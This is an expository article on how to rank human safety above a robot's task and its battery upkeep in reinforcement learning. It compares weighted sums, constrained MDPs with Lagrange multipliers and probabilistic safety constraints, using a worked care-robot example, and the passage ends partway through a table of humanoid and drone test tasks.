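# Ranking human safety above a robot's task and its own upkeep: constrained, lexicographic and thresholded formulations

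## Background: three goals and the trouble with adding them up

A robot that works near people has at least three goals: to avoid hurting anyone (human safety), to do its assigned work (the task), and to keep itself charged and undamaged (self-maintenance). These goals are usually compatible, but they can conflict. For example, a hospital robot with a half-empty battery may meet a patient in a narrow corridor while carrying medicine. Waiting is safest for the patient, but it delays the medicine and drains the battery. Almost everyone would put the patient first. Engineers have to express that priority mathematically, in a form a machine can optimise. The obvious way is to add the three goals up with a large weight on safety, but this leaves open how much safety the robot will give up for the other two.

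### Choices, rewards and costs

Researchers usually describe such a robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. Each state records what matters for the next choice, such as the robot's location, its remaining charge and whether someone is in the corridor. Actions are the moves the robot can make, such as waiting or driving on. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A reward scores every step, for instance 1 when the medicine arrives and 0 otherwise. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

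A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. For long or endless tasks, researchers discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a delivery now. Discounting keeps the total finite in endless tasks and helps learning algorithms. But it also counts an injury 100 steps from now as about 0.37 of an injury now, which is harder to defend than discounting a delivery.

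The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total of future reward after the robot takes that action and follows its policy from then on. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the chance of reaching each of them, and a′ is the action that the policy gives there. A robot with the right Q-values for the best policy needs no further foresight, since it can simply take the action with the highest one. If the transition probabilities are known, a computer can work the Q-values out. If they are unknown, the robot has to estimate Q-values from trial and error, which is reinforcement learning, and the gap between the estimates and the true values is the approximation error.

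Cost is a separate signal from reward and measures harm or damage. For example, it can be 1 on a step in which the robot injures someone and 0 on every other step. Like reward, cost has an expected total and Q-values. A designer can keep the two signals apart or subtract cost from reward and optimise the result.

### Where the ranking comes from

The idea of ranking the goals comes from fiction. In *Runaround*, a short story set on Mercury, Asimov (1942) gave robots three laws: do not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction; obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and protect your own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. These laws put human safety first, then the task, then self-maintenance. In the story's robot, Speedy, however, the lower two laws behave more like weights. Each law sets up a "potential" in his brain. Speedy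 is an expensive model with a strengthened third law, and he was ordered only casually to fetch selenium, so at a certain distance from the selenium pool, which gives off a corrosive gas, the two potentials balance and he runs in circles. The engineers add more gas to drive him back, but this only shifts the point of balance for a while. Finally, one of them walks out into lethal sunlight, and the first law immediately overrides the other two.

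Half a century later, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how a planning program could obey such a ranking. They wanted to know how to define harm, how to avoid it with a feasible amount of computation, how an agent should settle conflicts between its goals and avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They settled conflicts with a strict hierarchy. A "dont-disturb" constraint overrides any order, and an order overrides "restore" constraints, which tell the agent to clean up after itself. Their example is a software agent with orders to free disk space and a standing constraint against deleting files that have no copy on tape. The agent may copy a file to tape and then delete it, but it must refuse the order if deleting valuable files is the only way to free the space.

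Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a utility function, which scores every outcome, but set the idea aside because the agent might have to examine every plan to find the best one. Their planner can stop at the first acceptable plan, but it works only under the assumptions of classical planning: complete information, no changes in the world except those the agent causes, and actions with fully predictable effects. None of these assumptions holds for a robot in a hospital corridor. Everything the robot can do, including standing still, carries some small chance of harm, so a rule against any action that might hurt someone would forbid every option. The 1994 paper lists trade-offs and incomplete information among its open questions.

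### A care robot with four policies

In this invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, a care robot carries medicine down a corridor that people also use. Its designer is choosing among four policies. Each policy has a probability per trip of harming a person, of delivering the medicine, and of losing the robot (its battery runs out or it breaks down on the way). Each trip is short and has a clear end, so the example omits discounting.

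| Policy | Harm | Delivery | Robot loss | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait for a clear corridor | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.550 − 0.001w |
| B: pass slowly | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.935 − 0.002w |
| C: pass fast | 0.020 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.985 − 0.020w |
| D: stay on the charger | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 − 0.001w |

The last column is a weighted sum, one score made by multiplying each goal by a weight and adding. Here it is delivery, minus 0.5 times loss, minus w times harm, and the designer still has to choose w. C beats B as long as 0.985 − 0.020w exceeds 0.935 − 0.002w, which holds for w below 0.05/0.018, or about 2.8. From there B leads until w reaches 0.385/0.001 = 385, and above 385 A leads. D never wins. It carries the same chance of harm as A and scores 0.45 less on everything else. (A designer who put the weight on robot loss above 5 would see D overtake A.)

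Over 1,000 trips, switching from B to A prevents one injury on average, but it also means 350 fewer deliveries and 70 more robot losses. If each loss counts as half a delivery, the switch gives up the equivalent of 385 deliveries to prevent one injury. A designer who sets w at 300 is treating an injury as worth 300 deliveries, so the robot will squeeze past patients, whereas at 400 it will wait for them. Both weights are large, so deciding to put "a large weight" on safety does not determine which the robot will do.

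### The exchange rate inside a reward function

Designers seldom work this rate out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did it for them, using published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Utility theory assumes that there is some probability of success p at which staying parked and taking the gamble are equally good:

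G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

where G is the total reward of a drive. Solving for p gives the crash rate that the reward function tolerates. The same sum works for the care robot. Let a trip on which nothing happens score 0, a delivery 1, and a trip that ends in an injury −w. Then 1 − p = 1/(1 + w). With w at 10, a robot that injures someone on one trip in eleven and delivers on the other ten scores exactly as well as one left idle, and at any lower rate of injury the score favours sending it out.

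For cars, Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications, studied ten closely, and could do the calculation for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher total to the drive that crashes halfway than to the car that stays parked. The other two had the right order, but even the strictest of the nine allowed a policy to crash about 2,000 times as often as the estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine comes from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply. It is unlikely that any of the reward designers viewed crashes the way their numbers imply. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove satisfactorily.

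Light penalties have a practical defence. An untrained agent penalised heavily for every collision may learn that the best policy is never to move, and then it gathers no experience from which to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that this justifies starting training with a small weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, but it assumes the designer knows the true value.

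A weighted sum still trades one goal against another when its weights are stated openly. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a driving system whose designers set the weights by task priority, giving 0.8 to keeping a safe distance from obstacles, 0.2 to progress and 0.2 to a group of auxiliary terms. Safety gets two thirds of the total weight, but a gain of four points in progress still offsets a loss of one point in safe distance.

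### Why one weight does not travel

Suppose the care robot moves to a crowded ward where the corridor seldom clears, so that policy A now delivers on 0.30 of trips instead of 0.60, and nothing else changes. The boundary value of w between B and A rises from 385 to 685. With w still at 500, the robot now passes people instead of waiting for them, which doubles the chance of harm. A designer who believes that avoiding one injury is worth 500 deliveries should accept this, but one who chose 500 because it made the robot wait has to choose a new value for this ward and again for the next.

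Experiments with simulated robots show that behavior can be very sensitive to the penalty weight. In one task reported in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 produced policies that earned high reward but committed a great many safety violations, while a weight of 5 produced policies that kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports that the penalty has to be larger where a robot can earn a lot of reward, and that the same penalty can lead to a very poor policy where it can earn only a little. Across five simulated control tasks, *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) found no weight that worked well for all of them. Values of 0.1 or less tended to bring more reward and more violations, and values from 1 to 100 tended to bring less of both. Part of the problem may be the learning algorithm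 rather than the weight, since a policy that never earns any reward has probably got stuck in training and is not the best solution even to the problem as posed. Either way, the designer has to guess at another weight.

A designer might instead penalize only harm above a permitted level. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, explains that if the penalty is smooth, such as the square of the excess, the solution typically matches that of the original limit exactly only as the penalty coefficient goes to infinity. But large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the robot overcautious.

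In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the general objection that a weight fixes a trade-off but not the resulting level of safety. A weight also has no meaning by itself, because it compares quantities in different units. Lowering the weight on safety can look like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see and contest a change in a limit from "at most two injuries per thousand trips" to "at most five".

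They also point out that for some problems no weight gives the right answer. One example is minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals ε. If we instead minimise cos x + c · sin x, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which exceeds the limit by as much as possible, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 these two extremes tie, so no value of c gives the right answer. The care robot doesn't have this problem, since A, B and C are each the best option for some range of w. A neural network with millions of parameters may have it, and its designer has no easy way to check.

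Ramirez and colleagues intend all this for non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a weighted sum may be the better tool for soft preferences, and the 0.5 weight on robot loss looks like one of these. Fetching a stranded robot and missing a delivery both take up staff time, so a hospital can reasonably decide how many missed deliveries are as bad as one stranded robot. But most people would refuse to weigh an injury to a patient against deliveries in this way.

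Three other formulations don't use w. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), the best policy is the one with the most reward among those whose expected cost stays within a stated limit. A lexicographic order compares policies on human safety first, then uses the task to break ties, and self-maintenance to break any that remain. Thresholded ordering keeps the same ranking but gives a higher goal a fixed level above which further improvement doesn't count, so the next goal decides among all the policies that reach that level.

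## A limit on expected harm: the constrained Markov decision process

A constrained MDP takes harm out of the reward and puts a ceiling on it instead. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in a form they take from Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K.

Here π is a policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward, J_k(π) is its expected total of the k-th cost, and d_k is the limit on that cost. The constraints are feasible if at least one policy meets all of them.

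Much of the appeal, as Ramirez and colleagues argue, is that people can understand the limits. If a cost is 1 on every step where something bad happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the fraction of steps on which it happens. Roy and colleagues, who were training characters for video games, asked for an agent that keeps off dangerous ground 99% of the time and has energy left 99% of the time. Discounting makes such numbers harder to interpret, so they checked their limits against a plain average over all steps. They had also tried to get the same behaviour from penalty weights, with seven values for each weight. With two requirements, two of 49 training runs produced an agent that met both and still did its task well, and with three, none of 343 did.

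### Unused allowance is worth spending

Suppose the hospital allows the care robot at most five injuries per thousand trips, a harm limit of 0.005. The reward is the same as before: deliveries minus half the robot losses. Policy C, passing fast, is out because its harm is 0.020. Policy B, passing slowly, has a harm of 0.002 and scores 0.935, so it looks like the answer. But B uses less than half of the allowance, and the robot can earn more by passing fast now and then. If it does so on a share p of its trips and passes slowly on the rest, its harm is

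0.002 + 0.018p,

which reaches 0.005 at p = 1/6. The best policy therefore passes slowly on five trips in six and fast on one in six, picking at random, and it scores 0.943.

On average over 6,000 trips, this mix makes 5,740 deliveries, 40 more than passing slowly every time. It loses the robot 160 times instead of 180, but injures 30 people instead of 12. This is the correct solution to the problem as posed, though hardly anyone who asked for safety first would want it. Below the limit, additional safety has no value, so even the smallest gain in deliveries justifies any extra harm that stays within the limit. A designer who thinks of 0.005 as a worst case, and expects the robot to do better in practice, has set the limit too high.

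### The multiplier as a price

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn it back into a weighted sum and let the computer adjust the weights. The tool for this is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_k (J_k(π) − d_k),

where each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier λ_k that is zero or positive. Take any policy and look for the multipliers that make L as small as possible. If the policy keeps within every limit, no bracket is positive, so setting the multipliers to zero gives the smallest L, which is just the reward. If the policy breaks a limit, raising the multiplier on that limit pushes L down forever. Finding the policy for which this smallest value is highest is therefore the same problem as the CMDP.

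The dual problem reverses the order. It finds the policy that maximizes L for each fixed set of multipliers, then the multipliers that make this maximum lowest. This is easier because, with the multipliers fixed, L is an ordinary weighted sum that any reinforcement learning method can work on. The dual value is never lower than the true optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

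For the care robot with a limit of 0.005, the Lagrangians are:

- A: 0.550 + 0.004λ
- B: 0.935 + 0.003λ
- C: 0.985 − 0.015λ

As λ rises, the highest line changes from C to B at about 2.8 and from B to A at 385, just as it did with w, and D is never highest. The maximum falls along C and then rises along B, so it is lowest where B and C tie, at λ ≈ 2.8. Its value there is 0.943, exactly what the five-to-one mix earns, so the gap is zero.

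The multiplier is a price. Raising the harm limit by 0.001 would let the robot earn about 0.0028 more, which means that it is accepting one more injury for every 2.8 deliveries. The designer never chose this rate and may never see it, and few designers would have written it into a reward function on purpose. It also jumps as the limit moves:

| Harm limit | Best policy | Delivery | Robot loss | Price of an injury, in deliveries |
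|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | none | – | – | rises without end |
| 0.001 | A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 385 or more |
| 0.0015 | A and B, half each | 0.775 | 0.065 | 385 |
| 0.002 | B | 0.95 | 0.03 | anything from 2.8 to 385 |
| 0.005 | B on 5 trips in 6, C on 1 | 0.957 | 0.027 | 2.8 |
| 0.030 | C | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |

*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives every state its own multiplier and interprets the values in much the same way: zero where the limit makes no difference, finite where it binds, and infinite where no policy can meet it. The multiplier is easy to check after training, and a value of 2.8 deliveries would be a good reason to tighten the limit.

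During training the learner adjusts the price step by step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J − d)),

where η is the learning rate and J − d is the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. While the price is below 2.8, the robot passes fast and each update adds 0.015η. Above 2.8 it passes slowly and each update takes off 0.003η. The price therefore hovers around 2.8, with five updates spent passing slowly for each one spent passing fast. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes how to set the speeds: the networks that estimate Q-values learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest of all. The price then responds to settled behaviour rather than to noise.

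### What a zero duality gap promises

The gap is also zero beyond this toy example. Altman proved this, under certain conditions, for CMDPs with countably many states. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) later proved it for continuous states and actions, which suit robots better. They assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy meets every constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

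Their proof depends on mixing policies. Each policy determines the discounted share of time the robot spends on each action in each state. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and some policy produces any weighted average of two policies' shares. So if one policy has a harm of 0.002 and another has a harm of 0.020, there is a policy for every level of harm in between, and its reward lies on the straight line joining theirs. Without such mixtures, the care robot could do no better than 0.935 under its limit, and the dual value of 0.943 would be too high.

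The theorem means that limits and weights give the same set of best trade-offs. Using a limit doesn't make the robot capable of anything new, but it lets the designer set the level of harm directly. Solving the problem still requires finding the best policy for each weight, which Paternain and colleagues acknowledge may be intractable. In their test, an agent had to cross a river by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best path exactly for every weight. When they took a single learning step per weight instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it gets close to zero.

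The theorem also assumes that the robot can use any possible policy, whereas in practice it is usually limited to those a neural network can represent. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. The bound also grows with the multipliers, so it is weakest where limits are tight. As the paper acknowledges, the networks in common use often output only an average action and perhaps a spread around it. Such a network could not choose at random between passing slowly and passing fast, and would instead have to vary its speed around some middle value.

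Even the right multiplier λ may not determine the right policy. At λ = 2.8, passing slowly, passing fast and every mixture of the two have the same Lagrangian, although passing fast every time causes four times the permitted harm. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them. Tossing a fair coin at every move solves this. But if the agent instead maximizes a reward with a weight on each region, it either stays in one region forever or spends too little time in the two regions. The exception is when both weights equal 1, where every policy scores the same. As training moves the weights up and down, the agent switches between bad policies whose average is right.

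Whether the care robot always passes slowly or always passes fast therefore depends on when the engineer stops training and saves the latest policy. Keeping all the policies from training and drawing one at random would work, but storing them is impractical when the networks are large. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to train one policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and to keep updating the multipliers while the robot works. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the constraints with probability one, and that the reward comes within a small margin of the best. Updating an ordinary learner's network in the same way is slower. In their test, the policy switched about 8,000 updates after the multiplier had crossed the critical value, and violations accumulated in the meantime.

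If a care robot applies this remedy by updating its penalty weight on injury after every trip, a trip without an injury lowers the weight by 0.005η and a trip with one raises it by 0.995η. After hurting someone, the robot would pass slowly for about 200 trips and then start hurrying again, while its average injury rate exactly matched the hospital's limit.

This formulation depends on correct estimates, because the best policy's expected harm equals the limit and leaves no margin for approximation error. If the robot estimates the harm of passing fast at 0.010 when it is really 0.020, it will pass fast on three trips in eight, for an estimated overall harm of 0.005 and a real one of 0.00875. More data reduces the error slowly. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) proves that, with high probability, a learned mixture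 of policies exceeds each limit by at most ε, given a number of samples that grows as 1/ε². An ε of 0.01 is useless for a limit of 0.005, and reducing it to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples.

To guard against errors in the model, a designer might plan for the worst case over a range of possible transition probabilities, but the duality gap can then return. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value. The Lagrangian method may therefore miss the best policy in this worst-case setting.

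### Randomised policies and the starting state

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that never randomises, but a CMDP often doesn't, because a fixed rule can rarely use up an allowance exactly. Little randomising is needed, though. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, proved that with M constraints some best policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. For long-run average rewards, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (1989) shows that K constraints never require randomising in more than K states. A care robot with one harm limit therefore needs to randomise between two actions in at most one state. Patients may not accept this, since the person who meets the robot on a fast trip faces ten times the risk purely by chance.

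The best policy can also depend on where the robot started. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Moshe Haviv in which bad states may take up at most 0.125 of the time, on average. From the start, the process has an even chance of entering a branch where bad states take up 0.2 of the time, regardless of the actions chosen. Otherwise it reaches a state with a choice between an action that pays $10 a step and one that pays $20 a step but spends 0.1 of the time in bad states. If the process had started at that state, the best choice would be the $20 action, since 0.1 is below the limit. From the earlier start, the same choice would exceed the limit, because the average counts both branches, and half of 0.2 plus half of 0.1 is 0.15. The bad branch therefore restricts the choice even after the process has avoided it.

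The opposite case is worse for safety. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the chance of going broke and has a tiny chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below one in eleven, the best policy for a winner is to squander everything, because winning is too rare to affect the average much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft because they permit very harmful actions in situations that seldom arise. Suppose the care robot meets a running child on one trip in a thousand. It could injure the child every time and still use only 0.001 of its 0.005 limit.

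Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every course of events, rather than on average. No policy can do that in his example, because the unlucky branch exceeds the limit by itself. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the decision-maker controls, by leaving the unlucky branch out of the constraint and setting separate limits for the branches the choice leads to.

Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply a limit again after every history the robot can reach. Their example is a robot entering a narrow passage near people, where it is not enough that the risk was acceptable when the robot set out. If the care robot's limit applied again at 0.005 once it had begun to pass someone fast, with most of the danger still ahead, the robot could never pass fast, and the answer would be B.

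The stricter rule requires memory. In one example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the only rewarding action costs 1. The cost limit there is 0 for an agent that came from the first start and 1 for one that came from the second. An agent that ignores its past must never take the action, while one that remembers can take it whenever it came from the second start, which is half the time. Finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Policies with memory are easier to find. Gan and Mandal's algorithm carries forward only a target for the remaining reward and cost, and it runs in polynomial time if the designer accepts small errors in both.

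### Where self-maintenance goes

A CMDP can account for the robot's own upkeep in the reward or in a constraint. The example so far puts it in the reward, where each robot loss cancels the reward for half a delivery. This places the task and upkeep on the same level, below the harm limit, with an explicit exchange rate between them.

The alternative is to add a second constraint. Paternain and colleagues list not running out of battery among the requirements a robot may have to meet, and Roy and colleagues set a limit on running out. Suppose the hospital keeps the harm limit at 0.005, caps robot losses at 0.02, and makes deliveries the only reward. The five-to-one mix now breaks the loss limit, with losses of 0.027. The robot's best policy is to pass slowly on 17 trips in 28, pass fast on 5, and stay on the charger for the other 6. It delivers on 0.775 of trips instead of 0.957, and its harm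 is still 0.005.

Per thousand trips, the hospital gives up about 182 deliveries to avoid between six and seven robot losses. That is about 27 deliveries per loss avoided, although the hospital had valued a loss at half a delivery. The number of deliveries given up per injury prevented also rises, from 2.8 to 32.5, because the limit on robot losses now restricts the options. Making self-maintenance a constraint ranks it above the task, the reverse of Asimov's order, and equal to human safety. This doesn't reduce human safety as long as the robot can meet both limits.

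### When no policy meets the limits

If the hospital sets a harm limit of 0.0005, no policy complies, since even waiting for a clear corridor has a harm of 0.001. The CMDP then has no solution. The safest available policy doesn't count as one, because a CMDP ranks only policies that meet the limits.

A learning algorithm will still raise the multiplier by at least 0.0005η at every update. Once the multiplier passes 385, the robot waits for a clear corridor, which is its safest option. The growing multiplier leads to the right behaviour in this small example, but with neural networks it can ruin the training. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, describes an experiment in which one constraint stayed unmet for a long time. Its multiplier kept growing, the policy took larger and larger steps, the errors in the estimated Q-values grew out of control,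 and performance collapsed.

Conflicts between constraints are harder to foresee. Suppose the hospital wants harm of at most 0.001, delivery of at least 0.5, and robot loss of at most 0.05. Any two of these constraints can be met together. Policy A meets the limits on harm and delivery, D those on harm and loss, and B those on delivery and loss. But the harm limit leaves only A, D and mixtures of the two. The robot would have to choose A at least 80% of the time to meet the delivery limit and at most 50% of the time to meet the loss limit, so no policy, deterministic or randomized, meets all three.

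What the robot does now depends on details that nobody thought of as priorities. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that its algorithm diverges when the constraints are infeasible, but that the steps it takes settle on the smallest change to the limits that would make them feasible. "Smallest" here means the least sum of squares. The price update behaves in the same way on average, if the learning rates are equal and the robot finds the best policy at every price. For the care robot's three limits, the long-run averages would be as follows:

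| Unit for harm | Harm per trip (limit 0.001) | Delivery (at least 0.5) | Robot loss (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries per trip | 0.00121 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| Injuries per thousand trips | 0.00100 | 0.494 | 0.078 |

Both rows describe the same hospital with the same goals. When the designer counts injuries per trip, an excess of 0.0002 is tiny next to a shortfall of a few hundredths in the other goals, so the resulting policy sacrifices human safety, and patients suffer 21% more injuries than the limit allows. When the designer counts injuries per thousand trips, the policy keeps harm almost exactly at its limit and sacrifices the robot's upkeep instead.

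The unit used to measure harm affects how fast the penalty for an injury grows. Multiplying the harm cost by 1,000 makes each update to its multiplier 1,000 times larger, and it also makes each unit of the multiplier weigh 1,000 times as much against the other goals. The effective penalty for an injury then grows a million times as fast, as it would if the learning rate for harm were a million times higher. Engineers usually choose the unit and the learning rate to make training stable, but here these settings determine which of the three goals the robot sacrifices.

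### Repairs

One standard repair is to loosen the limits as little as possible. *A relaxation technique to ensure feasibility in stochastic control* (2016) first finds the relaxation with the lowest penalty that makes the constraints feasible, then optimises the original objective within the relaxed limits. With the impossible harm limit of 0.0005, the first step raises the limit to 0.001 and the second picks A over D because A earns more. This is sensible, and the designer can see how far the robot is from the original demand, but the hospital no longer has the limit it asked for. When several limits conflict, someone also has to decide how heavily to penalise relaxing each one, so weights are needed again whenever the limits cannot all be met.

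Capping the multipliers is simpler. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) shows that, for strategies in multi-step games, a cap turns an infeasible problem into one of minimizing the total violation. In effect, this penalizes any amount over the limits, with the cap serving as w. With a harm limit of 0.0005 and a cap of 300, the multiplier cannot reach 385, and the robot keeps passing people slowly, at four times the permitted harm. If the cap is raised to 400, the robot waits instead.

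Roy and colleagues keep the multipliers from dominating training by rescaling them so that they and the task's weight always add up to 1. In their experiments, this kept training stable while the agent was still learning how to meet a difficult constraint. But unmet constraints leave very little weight for the task, so the agent stops improving at it. Roy and colleagues therefore make success at the task a constraint as well. If the constraints cannot all be met at once, this adds one more competing demand.

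None of these repairs puts human safety first unless the designer specifies that priority separately. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) sets the priority by dividing the rules into hard ones, which the controller must always keep, and negotiable ones, which it may loosen by the smallest total amount needed. For the care robot, the harm limit of 0.001 could be hard and the other two negotiable. If those two count equally, the robot chooses A on 80% of trips and stays on the charger for the rest. It delivers on half of its trips, and the robot loss rises to 0.08.

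As that paper points out, several relaxations often tie for the smallest total. Suppose the hospital counts an excess in robot losses five times as heavily as an equal shortfall in deliveries. Then using A on any share of trips from 50% to 80% gives the same total of 0.15, although the delivery rate ranges from 0.35 to 0.5. The designer needs a further rule to choose among them. If the hard limit on harm is 0.0005, loosening the other two limits does not help, so the hospital has to accept more risk or keep the robot out of the corridor.

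## Learning under a limit: humanoid and flying robots

The care robot's designer knew how often each policy hurts someone. A robot that learns has to estimate this from experience, and it can hurt someone while it is still learning. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a humanoid robot and a small drone within a safety limit both during and after training. A CMDP normally limits the expected total cost, but they instead require a stated probability that the robot stays within a set of safe states for the whole run.

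### An average and a probability

In symbols, the requirement is

P(s_t is in C for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ,

where s_t is the state at step t, C is the safe set, T is the last step and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

Suppose the care robot is in an unsafe state whenever it is within half a metre of a patient, and each step in that state has a cost of 1. Policy X comes too close for one step on every trip. Policy Y stays far enough away on 99 trips in 100, but on the other it follows a patient too closely for 200 steps. X has an expected cost of 1 per trip and never completes a trip safely. Y has an expected cost of 2 and completes 99% of its trips safely. A limit of 1 on expected cost therefore allows X and rules out Y, while requiring a 95% probability of a safe trip does the opposite.

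Which rule is better depends on the kind of harm. If one step too close can injure someone, the probability rule is better. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) argue in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that keeping a safe distance on average is not enough for self-driving cars, because a collision takes a single time step. If harm builds up over time, like noise beside a patient's bed, expected cost is the better measure. The probability rule also gives the robot no reason to hurry back once it has left the safe set, because the run has already failed.

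The two rules are equivalent for the care robot's original numbers. An injury has a cost of 1 and a trip has at most one injury, so an expected cost of 0.005 is a 0.005 chance of failure. Stating the limit as a probability therefore doesn't stop the robot from taking all the risk the limit allows.

A strict enough limit on expected cost implies the probability requirement, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping that number at or below δ is therefore enough, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Policy Y easily meets the 95% requirement, yet its expected number of unsafe steps is two, which is 40 times a limit of 0.05.

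### How the method updates a policy

Mestres and colleagues start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and check each step against the constraint. One update goes as follows:

1. The current policy controls thousands of simulated robots at once (4,096 for the squatting task) for 24 to 32 steps each, and the program records rewards and safety costs.
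2. From these records the program estimates V, the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit. V is negative if there is room to spare. The program also estimates the gradient ∇V, which shows how V responds to changes in the network's parameters.
3. PPO proposes a change in the parameters that should increase the reward.
4. The program checks whether the proposed direction ξ satisfies αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0, where α and β are positive settings.
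5. If it does, the program makes the change. If not, it uses the nearest direction that does. If no direction satisfies the inequality, it moves in the direction that lowers the cost.

The term ∇V·ξ predicts how fast V will change, and the squared term adds a margin for error in that prediction. If V is −0.1, it can rise at a rate of at most 0.1α, and if V is +0.1, it must fall at a rate of at least 0.1α. The policy can approach its limit without crossing it if the estimates are exact and the steps are small. Unlike a Lagrangian method, this one doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so the correction depends on the current excess rather than the sum of past ones.

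The guarantee is weaker when the values are estimated. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts within its limit never exceeds it by more than a certain bound. This bound depends on systematic errors in the estimates plus a sampling error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows. For a policy that starts outside its limit, the bound on the excess is multiplied by 1 − αh at each update, where h is the step size. In the squatting experiment, αh is 0.00001 and training takes about 6,000 updates, so 94% of the initial excess could remain after training under the theorem. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved in practice, and that the experiments don't meet some of the assumptions, including the required number of runs.

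The experiments also differ from the theory. Training directly on the probability tended to stall, possibly because each run yields only one yes-or-no result, so Mestres and colleagues trained on an expected cost instead. An unsafe step adds 1 − δ/(T + 1) to the cost, a safe step subtracts at most δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must not exceed zero. With δ = 0.1 and 500 steps, it takes at least 4,999 safe steps to offset one unsafe step. Safe steps near the boundary subtract less, which encourages the robot to keep some distance from it.

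Without discounting, this cost guarantees the required probability. But the experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so a violation on the last of 500 steps counts for less than 1% of a violation on the first. With these numbers, the paper's upper bound on the failure probability is 3, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The paper gives a correction that restores the guarantee, but it would cut the allowance to about a thirtieth, and the experiments don't use it. The results are therefore evidence of how the method performs, but they don't prove that the robots meet the required probability.

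### Tests on a humanoid and a drone

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned three skills in simulation. The drone, a small quadcopter called a Crazyflie, had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds. Some obstacles moved at random and others headed straight for the drone. Each simulated episode lasted ten seconds.

| Task | Safe set | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20° and pitch within 29° either way, centre of pressure inside the area the feet support | 0.1 |
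| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 |
| Flying | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena | 0.05 |

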